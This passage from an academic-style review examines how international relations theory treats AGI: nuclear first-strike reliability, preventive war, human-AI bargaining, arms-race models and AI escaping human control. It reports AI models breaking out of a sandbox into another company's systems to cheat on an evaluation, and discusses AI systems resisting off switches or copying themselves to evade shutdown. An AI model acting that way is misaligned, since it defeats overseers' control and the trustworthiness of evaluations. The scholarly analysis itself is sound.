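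Proponents can always give the imagined AGI another power, so no defence against it counts against their claim, and the debate cannot help anyone choose a policy. Fearon adds that an AGI with unlimited powers would be a reason to destroy AI research everywhere, by force if necessary. Racing to build one would make little sense, because people could not trust even their own government with it. Advocates of racing therefore have to describe an AGI that can defeat nuclear forces but that a government can still hold safely.

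Some writers who take superintelligence more seriously have made related criticisms. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept for the sake of argument that superintelligence would bring a decisive advantage. They conclude that a race to build it would then be self-defeating, because rivals would have reason to attack first and a technology that could defeat a superpower's army could also threaten its makers.

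The Calvinball objection is a good rule for debate, but it does not show that any particular capability is impossible. It also applies to both sides, since Fearon lets the defender hide bombs in remote orbits and use communications that AGI cannot penetrate, without estimating the cost of either. Both sides could follow the rule by naming specific technologies, with costs and dates.

### How reliable a first strike must be

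If an attacker has to destroy 100 weapons and has a 99 percent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others, the chance of destroying them all is 0.99 to the power 100, or about 37 percent. The table gives this chance for other cases, counting a submarine, mobile launcher or silo as one weapon.

| Chance of destroying each weapon | All of 10 destroyed | All of 100 destroyed | All of 300 destroyed |
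|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% | Almost 0% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 5% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 74% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 97% |

Whether 90 percent is enough depends on the stakes. If the harm from retaliation would be a hundred times what the attacker hopes to gain, it can accept only about a 1 percent risk of retaliation, so it would need about a 99.99 percent chance of destroying each of 100 weapons.

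The attacker also needs to know that its forces are that reliable. To be 95 percent confident that fewer than one attempt in 10,000 fails, it would need about 30,000 realistic trials without a failure. AI could run that many simulations of an attack, but Fearon points out that they depend on many assumptions that nobody can check.

*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an online essay, argues that a first strike alone would probably fail but might succeed if the attacker's missile defences stopped the surviving missiles. If the strike has a 99 percent chance of destroying each weapon and the defences stop 90 percent of the rest, only one weapon in 1,000 gets through on average. The chance that none of 100 weapons gets through rises from 37 percent without defences to 90 percent with them.

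All these figures assume that each weapon survives or fails independently, which is the weak point of the calculation. Nuclear weapons depend on a shared command system to deliver the launch order, and one breach could disable many of them together. In the extreme case, a cyberattack has a 99 percent chance of disabling all 100 weapons and otherwise disables none. On average one weapon still survives, but the chance that none survives rises from 37 to 99 percent. Building another 100 silos would not help the defender if they relied on the same command system.

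Correlation also makes failure worse for the attacker. A failed strike usually leaves one or two weapons intact if the attempts to destroy them are independent, but a single cyberattack could leave all 100 intact because of one overlooked software update.

Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, whom Rodriguez interviewed for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, think a cyberattack is perhaps the most plausible way to prevent retaliation. Hackers could attack the networks that connect a command bunker to the weapons, even if the bunker is 700 metres underground, where it may be safe from bombs. However, Winter-Levy and Lalwani add that the attacker cannot test its malware on the real target.

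Fearon answers that states can isolate their command systems much more thoroughly and protect radio orders with strong encryption and printed tables of random codes. Fearon also argues that a breach would be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before communications returned.

Each answer has limits:

- Isolation can fail. The Stuxnet malware damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant whose control computers had no internet connection. Fearon also concedes that large parts of a command system must use electronic communications.
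- A random code that people use only once is mathematically unbreakable, but someone has to print, deliver and guard it, and an attacker could bribe or deceive that person.
- A temporary breach may last long enough. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* points out that a few minutes or hours of paralysis would let the attacker hunt down weapons one after another instead of destroying them all at once.

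Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, an article for the legal website Lawfare, suggest that defending states might go further by letting more people order a launch or building "dead hand" systems that fire automatically unless someone stops them. Cutting communications would then no longer prevent retaliation. They acknowledge that such systems would also make an accidental or unauthorized launch more likely.

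### Whether defenders can adapt in time

Fearon assumes that a threatened state can adapt even without AGI. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, doubts that such a state could afford to adapt. An attacker has to do six things: prevent a launch on warning, destroy the submarines, destroy the mobile launchers, destroy the silos, stop any surviving missiles, and overcome the taboo against using nuclear weapons. Pimpale argues that these have been too expensive rather than physically impossible, and that AI could cut the cost of military hardware tenfold by the mid-2030s.

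In one example, a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, so the missile's owner has the cost advantage. If AI cut the interceptor's price to $100,000, the defender would have the advantage instead, but that would be a hundredfold cut. The tenfold cut that Pimpale forecasts would only make the two prices equal.

Even a tenfold cut in costs is hard to derive from the evidence. Pimpale uses the accounts of two rocket companies, which spend roughly half to two-thirds of their money on research and administration, mostly desk work. If AI did all of that work for free, total costs would still be a third to a half of what they are now. The remaining savings would have to come from production and parts. Pimpale expects some savings there, because much of the price of a specialized part covers its design and testing.

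Estimates for missile defence are also discouraging. According to *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, the United States would need more than 1,600 interceptors in orbit to reliably stop a single North Korean Hwasong-18, because most of them would be over the wrong part of the Earth at any moment. At that rate, 30,000 interceptors could stop about 19 such missiles launched together from one area. That might be enough to stop the missiles left after a successful first strike, but not a large intact arsenal.

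Pimpale makes a stronger case on submarines. Radar satellites can sometimes detect a moving submarine's wake, laser satellites might detect a submarine within 200 metres of the surface in clear weather, and underwater drones could then follow it. A poorer rival could respond by building more weapons, but each might cost more to build than to destroy. Pimpale does not discuss smuggled bombs or nuclear torpedoes, which are central to Fearon's reply.

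AGI may give a state lasting dominance over some rivals but not others. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that China could probably keep adapting because it has its own AI industry, that Russia would find it harder, and that small nuclear powers would be the most exposed.

### What the leader would gain if deterrence held

Goldstein and Salib argue that nuclear deterrence matters more than who wins the AI race. If AGI leaves deterrence intact, the winner will not rule the world. If AGI undermines it, everyone is in danger whoever wins, because threatened states will take desperate measures to preserve their ability to retaliate.

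The winner could still gain a great deal in the first case. Nuclear threats are credible only when a state's most important interests are at stake, and American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine. A state with AGI might therefore win proxy wars and other limited conflicts. Goldstein and Salib expect that if the United States lost the race, it could still defend its own territory but might be unable to stop China from expanding in the South China Sea. Fearon also accepts that early users of AGI might seize marginal territory, although he guesses that AGI would help defenders more than attackers.

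The state leading in AGI might also dominate without a war. It could make a series of small demands, none worth a nuclear exchange, or wait for its rivals' economies to fail. Fearon is right that wealth does not let a state seize a nuclear-armed rival's capital, but the Soviet Union broke up despite having thousands of nuclear weapons. North Korea, however, has stayed independent through decades of poverty. IR scholars can study dominance without war using ordinary historical evidence.

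### Which objections evidence could settle

Some of these objections are about facts, and others are about what counts as a good argument.

| Objection | Kind | What would help to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker cannot find every weapon | Empirical | Progress in sensors and in ways of evading them |
| Defenders can adapt in time | Empirical | The cost and building time of new weapons and countermeasures |
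| States can protect their command systems | Empirical | Trial attacks by a state's own hackers, mostly secret |
| Nobody would trust an untested first strike | Partly empirical | How leaders have treated untested plans, and how much risk they accept |
| Proponents may not give AGI unlimited powers | About argument | No evidence; proponents can meet it by specifying what AGI does |
| A race makes no sense if the winner cannot be trusted or will be attacked | About argument | Checking whether the case for racing is consistent |

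IR reviewers can judge the last two unaided, but they would need engineers for the first three, and engineers may not have an answer yet. The OpenAI paper *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario in which AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times as fast from 2030. By 2040 the field would have made a century of progress, and the last of the US Navy's twelve planned Columbia-class submarines would not yet have made its first deployment. Pruet and colleagues offer this as an illustration and say the technical uncertainty is too large for numerical estimates.

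### How a false belief could cause a war

In another chapter of the RAND volume, Karl Mueller argues that leaders' beliefs about AGI matter more for peace than what AGI can do. A state that expects to fall far behind may start a preventive war while it still can.

In a simple version, a government thinks there is a probability *b* that its rival's AI project will lead to domination. An attack on the project has a probability *s* of preventing this and an expected cost *C*, including the risk of a wider war. Being dominated would cost *D*. Attacking seems worthwhile when

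*b* × *s* × *D* > *C*

If domination would be 20 times as bad as the losses from attacking, and the attack has an even chance of working, the government has reason to attack once its estimate of the probability of domination, *b*, exceeds 10 percent. The formula does not include the true probability. Even if Fearon is right about nuclear deterrence, a war could start because leaders in Beijing or Washington disagree with him.

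Mueller does not predict such a war, because he thinks the obvious consequences will usually deter great powers from large attacks, and that China might prefer to let the United States build AGI first and then copy it. He worries more about small attacks that a government expects to keep secret, since they could escalate. He also sees a conflict between two ways of preventing these attacks. A state cannot fully protect its data centres while also reassuring rivals by leaving those centres exposed to sabotage, as Hendrycks and colleagues recommend.

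A state might also reassure rivals by promising not to exploit a decisive advantage. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) draw on Fearon's theory of how states make threats and promises believable, for example by making them costly to break. They find that this promise is hard to believe if the advantage is certain, because a dominant state could ignore most penalties for breaking it. The promise is more believable if rivals doubt that such an advantage is possible.

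Mueller therefore advises the leading state not to exaggerate what AGI can do for its armed forces. He admits that the US government has little influence over such exaggeration compared with AI companies, which attract investors by making large claims. Some military writers also make large claims. In an article for Marine Corps University Press, Zweibelson calls for a "techno-eschatological war philosophy" to help the "Free World" win the AGI race.

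Mueller's argument depends on what Chinese leaders believe about AGI, but he offers no direct evidence of their beliefs. Delaney reports that influential people in China seem more likely than those in the United States to doubt that current AI methods will lead to superintelligence.

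## Why loss of control did not fit theories about states

The dominance claim is about rival states, so theorists could test it against what they knew of nuclear deterrence. The central actor in the loss-of-control claim is an AI system with aims that no government gave it. Most IR theories do not account for such an actor.

James Fearon's chapter in the volume by Kreps and colleagues takes up a list of five security problems that AGI might cause and responds to most of them at length. The exception is the emergence of "artificial entities with their own agency", on which he has no "considered views". Fearon was writing about nuclear deterrence, so this is probably caution more than dismissal. But he also wrote one of the best-known theories of why wars happen, and he did not apply it to AI.

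Fearon also doubts that anyone can usefully define superintelligence, since nobody can yet conceive of it. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be probable even if it is hard to conceive of, as viruses would have been before modern medicine.

### States as the actors

Realists start from anarchy, which in IR means that no authority stands above states, so each state must look after its own survival. Liberal theorists add trade, institutions and domestic politics, and constructivists add ideas and norms, but the actors are still people and the organizations they run. Weapons matter because states own them and decide when to use them.

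Many theorists treat a state as if it were one rational person, usually without defending the idea. Alexander Wendt defended it, claiming in 1999 that "states are people too". An abstract for the British International Studies Association's June 2026 conference (BISA 2026) credits Wendt with showing that the state can be more than a metaphorical agent. It also objects that later defenders made a state's agency depend on how closely the state resembles a human.

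The assumption is reasonable for most weapons, since a missile has no interests. It also explains why IR scholars wrote about automated command systems that malfunction or act too fast, but not about systems with aims of their own. Those failures are a government's mistakes with its equipment, whereas a system with its own aims might be an opponent that has no capital city, runs on servers in several countries and nominally belongs to a private company.

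### Humanity as the object of security policy

Nathan Sears kept states as the actors but changed what they should protect. National security is about protecting states, and human security is about protecting individual people. In *Existential Security*, Sears (2020) proposed a third framework for protecting humanity as a whole from human-made threats that could destroy civilization or cause extinction. The memorial essay *Nathan Sears* lists AGI among these threats, along with nuclear weapons, engineered pandemics and climate change.

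Seva Gunitsky, who served on Sears's doctoral committee, describes the underlying theory in a September 2026 essay (Gunitsky (2026), in *We’re all going to die?*). Sears argued that since the invention of nuclear weapons, each state's survival has increasingly depended on what the others do, a condition he called "survival interdependence". Treating a shared threat to survival as a matter of national security can therefore make it worse. For example, a government that fears a rival's AI may rush development of its own, which endangers both countries.

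Sears's framework makes loss of control a subject for IR without requiring a theory of how machines behave. If a Californian company lost control of a superintelligence, China would be in danger too. But the framework treats AI, like a pandemic, as a hazard that states must manage. It doesn't help readers judge whether an AI would resist correction, which is the most disputed part of the claim that people could lose control of it.

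In *Existential security*, Hobson and Corry (2023) object to the framework on political grounds. Sears drew on securitization theory, which examines how people present an issue as an urgent threat to justify exceptional measures. Hobson and Corry doubt that this logic, which grew out of the practices of sovereign states, can simply be applied to the whole planet. Someone would have to decide what humanity needs, and Hobson and Corry fear that the powerful would present their own interests as everyone's.

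They also distinguish threats, which lead directly to harm, from risks, which are conditions that could make harm possible later. An AI that might escape control in ten years is a risk in this sense. Governments that treated it as an emergency could justify exceptional measures for as long as the possibility lasted. This is a good reason to choose a response carefully, but it doesn't affect how likely loss of control is.

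Sears died in a fire in Montreal in March 2023, aged 35, before he could develop the framework further. He had received his doctorate from the University of Toronto in 2022, and Gunitsky writes that the dissertation would have become a book. The day before his death, Sears presented a paper on great-power rivalry and human survival at the International Studies Association's conference. Others have taken up the framework, though not always for AI. *Addressing humanity’s failure to establish existential security* (Lewis-Jones, 2025) applies it to nuclear weapons.

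### Machines as agents

In *AI and the future of IR*, Toni Erskine asks whether a machine could be an actor in world politics and argues that the discipline has neglected the question of what makes something an agent. The article appeared in the Review of International Studies, a refereed IR journal outside the leading five, in an anniversary issue about the next fifty years of global politics.

Erskine studies moral agents, which can have duties and deserve blame. IR scholars already deal with two kinds, individual people and formal organizations such as states. A state is not conscious, but people can still blame it for starting a war because it has procedures for gathering information, making decisions and carrying them out. If an organization can qualify without consciousness, a machine might too, and Erskine calls this third possibility synthetic moral agency.

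Erskine argues that no existing machine is a moral agent, because none has "reflexive autonomy". A moral agent would have to examine the instructions its makers gave it, be able to change them, and act for reasons of its own. By this standard, a naval defence system that finds and fires at targets unaided is autonomous only in a weak sense.

The comparison with organizations is a strong argument against the view that only humans can act in world politics. Erskine uses it mainly to warn about a nearer danger, that people will treat their tools as agents and stop feeling responsible for the results. A soldier who approves every target the computer suggests has in effect stopped deciding. This resembles the gradual version of the loss-of-control claim, but Erskine is concerned with responsibility in war and deliberately leaves existential threats aside.

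Reflexive autonomy is a sensible test of whether an AI can be blamed, but a poor test of whether it is dangerous. An AI that copied itself to other computers so that nobody could interrupt its task could escape all human control without ever considering whether the task was worth doing. Erskine would still class that AI as a tool.

### Bargaining between humans and AI

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies Fearon's bargaining model of war, developed in *International Organization* in 1995, to AI.

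Two sides, A and B, compete for resources with a total value of 1. If they fight, A wins with probability *p*, and the war destroys a share *d* of the resources. The expected value of fighting is

for A: *p* × (1 − *d*)

for B: (1 − *p*) × (1 − *d*)

The shares that the two sides can expect from war add up to 1 − *d*, where *d* is the fraction of the resources that war would destroy. Because this total is less than 1, there is always a peaceful division that both sides prefer to war. For example, if each side has an even chance of winning and war would destroy 20 percent of the resources, each can expect 40 percent from fighting, so both would prefer any deal that gives each of them more than 40 percent.

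Goldstein thinks two of the usual explanations for war would apply especially strongly to humans and AI. The first is that the sides may disagree about who would win. If humans and the AI each believe they have a 70 percent chance of winning, and each expects fighting to yield 56 percent of what is at stake after the losses from war, no deal can give both sides that much. Such disagreement is likely because an AI's score on a multiple-choice test is a poor guide to how it would fight, and there are no earlier wars of this kind to learn from. Many people may also refuse to believe that a machine could be an opponent.

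The second explanation is that one side may be growing stronger. Suppose there are two periods, each with resources worth 100, and that whoever wins a war in the first period controls both. Humans have a 90 percent chance of winning now but only a 20 percent chance later, and war destroys a fifth of what the winner gets. Fighting now is worth 0.9 × 160 = 144 to them. If they keep the peace, the AI can offer them all 100 in the first period, but in the second it needs to offer only the 0.2 × 80 = 16 they could then expect from fighting. The total is 116, so humans would do better to attack at once. The AI could promise more, but humans could not make it keep the promise.

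An off switch creates the same problem. An AI that accepts one becomes weaker in every later dispute, as do humans if they give it up. Goldstein compares this to a dispute over the Golan Heights, high ground that would give its holder an advantage in the next war.

A war between humans and AI might be hard to limit once it began. Thomas Schelling observed that enemies often stop at obvious lines, such as a river or the distinction between soldiers and civilians. These limits work best when both sides have similar things to lose. An AI might have no civilians or cities, and its data centres might be in human cities. Goldstein's proposals include measuring AI capabilities better, capping their growth, and giving AI systems political rights or even a territory such as Antarctica.

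Goldstein's paper makes fuller use of IR theory than any other attempt to bring loss of control into the discipline. It explains how war between humans and AI could break out even if both sides were rational and wanted to avoid it. But it starts from the assumption, taken from AI safety research, that humans and AI have conflicting goals.

The model also assumes that the two sides are roughly matched. Goldstein says it does not apply to an AI far stronger than humans, just as it does not apply to people who step on anthills. In the formula, if the AI is almost certain to win and war would destroy almost nothing, fighting is worth nearly 1 to the AI, so there is almost nothing to bargain over. The model therefore covers the period when an AI is strong enough to fight but might still lose, and an intelligence explosion could make that period very short. It also does not cover humans who hand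 over control little by little, since they may never face a choice between war and a deal.

### Deterrence and the control of armies

In his essay, Gunitsky asks why political scientists have said so little about AI as a threat to human survival. He says he has seen "almost nobody in my field" asking how such a threat would change global politics. His impression, which is not based on a survey, is that many colleagues probably distrust the warnings of AI executives, and he thinks they are right to. He still considers the subject worth discussing because even a tiny chance of extinction matters and governments are already reacting. A few days before he wrote, China's state security minister had warned that American AI endangered Chinese infrastructure.

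Gunitsky doubts that nuclear deterrence, the obvious theory to borrow, applies to AI. John Herz wrote in 1957 that air power and nuclear weapons had broken the "hard shell" that once protected states. Gunitsky adds that deterrence works because every country can now lose its people and cities if it misbehaves. An AI has no cities, population or industry to lose. Humans could threaten to switch it off, but the threat works only if the AI expects to be punished and cares about its own survival. A system that can copy itself to another server may do neither.

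He proposes civil-military relations as a better model. A government gives its army enough force to defend the country, which is also enough to overthrow the government. Researchers analyse this as a principal-agent problem, where one party relies on another that may not do as it is told. In a simple version, the agent disobeys when

*b* > *q* × *P*

Here *b* is what the agent gains by disobeying, *q* is the chance that the principal finds out, and *P* is how bad the punishment would be for the agent. An officer who plots a coup risks prison or death, so *P* is large. If an AI does not mind being shut down, *P* is close to zero, and even perfect monitoring will not deter it. Gunitsky's objection to nuclear deterrence therefore also applies to this part of his own model.

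Rulers who distrust their generals also use methods that do not depend on fear. They divide the command, restrict the flow of information between units and promote loyal officers over competent ones. Gunitsky compares this "coup-proofing" to AI safety measures such as sandboxes, the isolated environments in which developers test their systems. Both reduce the danger by limiting what the agent can do, but a coup-proofed army fights less well and a restricted AI is less useful. This part of the comparison is the most valuable because it leads to a prediction researchers can test, that the companies and governments under the most competitive pressure will be the first to loosen the restrictions.

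Torges (2026), in *Single points of failure in military AI command*, points out that human soldiers can refuse an illegal order, so one mistake or one traitor at the top seldom leads to catastrophe. AI forces may lack this safeguard, so a single hack or misaligned system might turn much of the force against its own side. Dividing an army among rival generals helps little if they are all copies of the same program. Torges suggests borrowing safeguards from nuclear command, such as limiting how much of the force any one part of the network can reach.

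*Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* (Gunitsky 2026) discusses how AI might serve dictators. It introduces an article Gunitsky wrote with Bruce Schneier for *Foreign Affairs*, which argues that AI could let autocrats watch their subordinates more closely or replace them. But if AI systems can disobey too, a dictator who replaces his officers with them still has an agency problem.

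The civil-military model is mainly about politics inside one state. It can suggest how a government or company might control its AI, but not how other states would react if that control failed.

### Loss of control as a risk of an arms race

Rendall and colleagues argue that a race to superintelligence between the United States and China would carry three dangers. The United States might lose, the race might cause a war, and humans might lose control of AI. IR scholars know the first two from earlier arms races. The third would also change the structure of world politics. A state that gained a decisive advantage could replace anarchy with a hierarchy under its own rule, but if a superintelligence escaped control, "it might itself become the hierarch".

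The argument's premise is that careless development is faster than safe development. A government that fears losing will therefore spend less time on safety research, keep its work secret and avoid cooperating with its rival. The least cautious developer can then decide the outcome for everyone. If ten developers each had an independent 5 percent chance of releasing an AI they could not control, there would be about a 40 percent chance that at least one of them did.

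A theory of arms races can explain why governments might build a technology they know could destroy them. It also suggests that rivals have reason to share what they learn about safety as a remedy, since no state gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligence. During the Cold War, the United States similarly gave the Soviet Union information about locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons.

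However, the theory cannot show that an AI built in haste would turn against its makers. If giving AI the intended aims proved easy, a race would add little danger of this kind. Rendall and colleagues support the technical premise partly by comparing AI to states in neorealist theory. They add to Bostrom's argument about power and survival the claim that actors that do not seek power lose influence to those that do. But neorealists derive this behaviour from anarchy. A new AI starts out under the authority of a company that trains it, inspects it and can shut it down, so its behaviour depends on how well the company does these things, which neorealism does not explain.

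Rendall and colleagues also compare humans speculating about a superintelligence's military powers to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. If the comparison is right, nobody could predict what such an AI would do, which limits Rendall and colleagues' analysis as much as Fearon's.

### Whether the question belongs to computer science

All five attempts depend on technical premises that IR scholars cannot test. Without dismissing the danger, a sceptical reviewer could conclude that loss of control is a question for computer scientists until somebody builds an AI that pursues its own aims. Until then, a journal that requires empirical research would have nothing to publish. No editor of the five journals seems to have given this reason in public, so its influence on their decisions is a guess.

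Incidents in 2026 weakened the objection, because reviewers can no longer call rule-breaking by AI systems purely hypothetical. In July, for example, OpenAI models broke out of a sandbox and into another company's systems to cheat on an evaluation. Rendall and colleagues cite investigations of this and other incidents as evidence that AI systems knowingly break rules meant to constrain them.

In *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, Steckler (2026) accepts that such incidents are serious but doubts that they are precursors of an AI overthrowing governments by military force. Steckler would rather focus on poorly controlled AI in the armed forces, partly because national security professionals are likely to dismiss stories of a takeover. Steckler's doubt is a fair reading of the evidence, because an AI that cheats on a test has evaded its makers' control but has not shown that it wants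 power or could hold out against a government. Whether more capable systems could do so is still mainly a technical question.

The incidents also raise political questions. Csernatoni (2026) writes in *Humanity's Promethean Gap with AI*, an article for the security website War on the Rocks, that the companies developing frontier AI keep considerable power to define its risks and the terms on which others examine it. Scholars can study that power now, using incident reports, company decisions and government statements.

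Loss of control could also cause problems between states. If an American company's AI broke into Chinese computers without orders, Beijing would have to decide whether to believe it was an accident. IR scholars have long studied how governments misread one another's intentions, and they could apply that work here without first settling whether the AI had aims of its own.

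## Interdisciplinary journals that published superintelligence strategy, 2014 to 2022

Writers on superintelligence published peer-reviewed work in these years, but mostly outside IR journals. The two most useful journals for them were AI & Society, which covers technology and its social effects, and Global Policy, which Durham University publishes with Wiley. Global Policy carried two articles by Bostrom, one on existential risk and one on openness in AI research, as well as Sears's proposal for existential security. Futures, a journal about long-term change, also suited such work.

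The rest was scattered across journals in different fields. *Optimising peace through a Universal Global Peace Treaty* (Carayannis and Draper, 2022) cites three papers that a scholar reading only IR journals would have missed: a survey of responses to catastrophic AGI risk from *Physica Scripta*, a physics journal; a model of the paths to a superintelligence catastrophe from a computing journal; and an article on AI peacekeepers from *Big Data and Cognitive Computing*.

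### What these journals wanted

Under AI & Society's *Notes for Reviewers*, a paper can contribute an "over the horizon" view of technology and society or challenge existing orthodoxies. Reviewers must consider whether it gives a critical overview of current research. A paper can give such an overview without new data, but World Politics would not accept such a paper.

AI & Society also has an Open Forum section for strategic ideas and critical reviews. Outside experts referee these submissions, as they do the journal's main papers. Carayannis and Draper's article appeared in this section, and the journal accepted it 52 days after receiving it. AI & Society also published short papers, such as the six-page race model described below, whereas International Security has a minimum of 8,000 words.

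No public record shows who reviewed these articles. A journal about AI and society presumably uses computer scientists, philosophers and sociologists as reviewers more than specialists in war. They could judge the technological premises of the AGI arguments better than most IR scholars could, but they would be less likely to notice when an author had overlooked decades of research on deterrence or arms races.

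The difference between the fields may have narrowed since. AI & Society seeks research articles that are "methodologically sound and empirically strong", according to a scope statement reproduced by the aggregator Paperity. The journal still has a separate Open Forum section.

### A model of a race to build AI

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) used game theory to ask how much safety competing developers would give up to finish first. All three worked with the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford that Bostrom directed. The institute issued the paper as a technical report, and *AI & Society* published it in 2016.

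In the report, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability between 0 and a maximum, *µ*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

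Suppose every team knows every other team's capability, and the leader is ahead of the next team by *D*. To overtake, the follower must set its safety just below *s* − *D*, where *s* is now the leader's safety. The follower can therefore expect:

- *s* × (1 − *e*) if it lets the leader win;
- about *s* − *D* if it overtakes.

Overtaking does not pay when

*s* − *D* ≤ *s* × (1 − *e*), or equivalently *s* ≤ *D* ÷ *e*

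The leader can therefore keep its safety at *D* ÷ *e* without losing the race, or at 1 if *D* is at least *e*. Armstrong and colleagues state this result without the intermediate algebra, but it follows from their assumptions.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60 percent. The follower would have to cut its own safety to 0.2 to win, but its expected payoff is 0.2 either way. If enmity rises to 1, the follower drops all its precautions, the leader's safety falls to 0.2, and the chance of disaster rises to 80 percent.

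When enmity is below 1, the model also has less safe equilibria, meaning outcomes in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. With the same lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety can be stable at any level between 0.2 and 0.4 if the follower's is 0.2 lower. The formula gives the safest of these outcomes, where the teams would stop if they started with full precautions and cut them back gradually. Armstrong and colleagues suggest a real race might go this way.

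They also considered teams that know only their own capability and teams that don't know any team's capability, including their own. The table uses their formulas with *µ* = 1, where the largest possible difference in capability is worth as much as dropping every precaution.

| Chance of disaster | Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | Two teams, *e* = 1 | Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | Five teams, *e* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
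| Teams know nobody's capability | 0% | 50% | 60% | 80% |
| Teams know only their own | 56% | 67% | 72% | 83% |
| Teams know everyone's | 42% | 67% | 67% | 83% |

Less enmity and fewer teams make the race safer in every row. Surprisingly, the race is safest when teams know no one's capability, including their own. Sharing information can still help in some cases. For example, when enmity is 0.5, teams that know everyone's capability are safer than teams that know only their own.

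This changes when capability matters more than risk-taking. If teams know only their own capability, just the weak ones cut corners, and a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too. If teams know everyone's capability, even a very strong leader cuts corners when another team is close behind. With two teams, enmity of 1 and *µ* = 2, the chance of disaster is 33 percent when teams know only their own capability and 42 percent when they know everyone's.

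Armstrong and colleagues used no IR theory. They call their subject an arms race, but the report's seven references include no study of one. The model could still have interested an IR journal, since International Organization had published Fearon's bargaining model of war in 1995. A reviewer there would probably have asked three things:

- Why can the teams do nothing but choose a level of safety? States can also spy, sabotage, negotiate or attack.
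- How could anyone measure enmity? The result depends heavily on it, and a government may not know how much a rival fears its success.
- Does the model fit any past race? Historians could check, for instance, whether American and Soviet nuclear engineers took more risks when the other side seemed close.

Armstrong and colleagues also leave out enmity above 1, where a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's victory, saying it is beyond the scope of their paper. A scholar of great-power rivalry would want to know whether any government thinks that way.

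### Openness in AI research

Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, published in Global Policy in May 2017, examined the consequences of AI developers sharing what they know. Sharing reduces the leader's lead in a race, and when everyone knows the others' capabilities, the leader's safety depends on the size of that lead. At the time, researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu were publishing much of their work, and OpenAI had made openness part of its brand.

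Bostrom distinguishes the control problem of how to make an AI do what its designers intend from the political problem of how to ensure that whoever commands a powerful AI uses it for the common good.

Openness makes the control problem harder because it shrinks the leading developer's lead, and a developer with a small lead cannot slow down without being overtaken. If the last part of a safety method takes six months and cannot start until the rest of the AI is finished, a developer with a one-year lead can do this work and still finish first, but one with a one-month lead cannot. The same is true if a safe AI runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one.

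But openness may also reduce enmity, because developers who expect to share the benefits have less reason to hurry. In the race model, halving the lead from 0.2 to 0.1 halves the leader's safety unless enmity halves too. Bostrom does not estimate how much openness would change the lead or enmity.

The political consequences are mixed. Openness makes it less likely that a small group will keep the benefits of AI for itself, but it also makes a "singleton" less likely, which is Bostrom's term for a world order with one decision-making agency at the top. He thinks a singleton might prevent disasters that a divided world could not, for example if engineered organisms became cheap to release and very expensive to defend against.

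Whether openness helps large or small groups depends on what limits progress. If everyone has the same algorithms, computing power matters more, and rich states and companies have most of it. But if AI needs only one more idea, openness helps small groups. Bostrom shows this with a simple model in which a project must find three ideas by itself. If a lone researcher has a 10 percent chance of finding each idea, the chance of finding all three is 0.1 percent. Ten researchers working together have a 65 percent chance of finding each idea and a 28 percent chance of finding all three, so they are 276 times as likely to succeed as the lone researcher. If others have already published two of the ideas, the group is only 6.5 times as likely to succeed.

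Bostrom recommends sharing safety techniques and organizational goals. He is more cautious about sharing code and scientific results, at least in the final stages of development, and he calls his conclusions tentative.

The article discusses several IR ideas under other names. A singleton is close to what IR scholars call hierarchy, the opposite of anarchy. The fear that attack will become easier than defence is central to research on the offence-defence balance, which Jervis's 1978 article in World Politics helped to establish. Bostrom also compares a world of competing AIs to seventeenth-century Europe, with humans in the position of small principalities seeking protection from strong states. He cites no IR research on these ideas, and he cites a blog for the idea that robots might weaken nuclear deterrence by tracking submarines.

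An IR reviewer would have asked for that research and for historical evidence. American secrecy about the bomb after 1945, followed by the sharing of civilian nuclear technology in the 1950s, would have been a useful comparison. The reviewer might also have encouraged Bostrom to develop a brief point about nationalization. He expects openness about capabilities to help a government nationalize an AI project at the right moment, and openness about code to make nationalization harder because the work would already have spread abroad. Scholars could test both claims on other technologies.

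### AI systems as military rivals

Armstrong and colleagues, like Bostrom, write mainly about competition between developers. In *Military AI as a Convergent Goal of Self-Improving AI*, Turchin and Denkenberger extend the competition to the AI systems themselves. The chapter appeared in *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security*, a 2018 collection edited by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Yampolskiy gave them the idea for it, so the chapter went through a different kind of selection from an unsolicited manuscript at a journal.

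They argue as follows:

1. An AI with goals that affect the whole world will conflict with its makers, governments, rival developers and other AIs.
2. It cannot be sure of achieving its goals unless it can defeat them.
3. It therefore acquires weapons or other means of coercion, even if its goals are benevolent.
4. An AI that cooperates with its owners will improve faster than one that has to escape from them first, which favours projects run by armed forces.
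5. An arms race between states therefore becomes a race to build AI, and then an arms race between AIs.

The last step requires several advanced AIs to exist at about the same time. Turchin and Denkenberger calculate that if 1,000 teams succeeded at random times within one year, the first two would finish about eight hours apart. They admit that most AI teams are not trying to build AGI. With ten teams, the average gap would be about 33 days, which might be long enough for a fast-improving AI to get far ahead.

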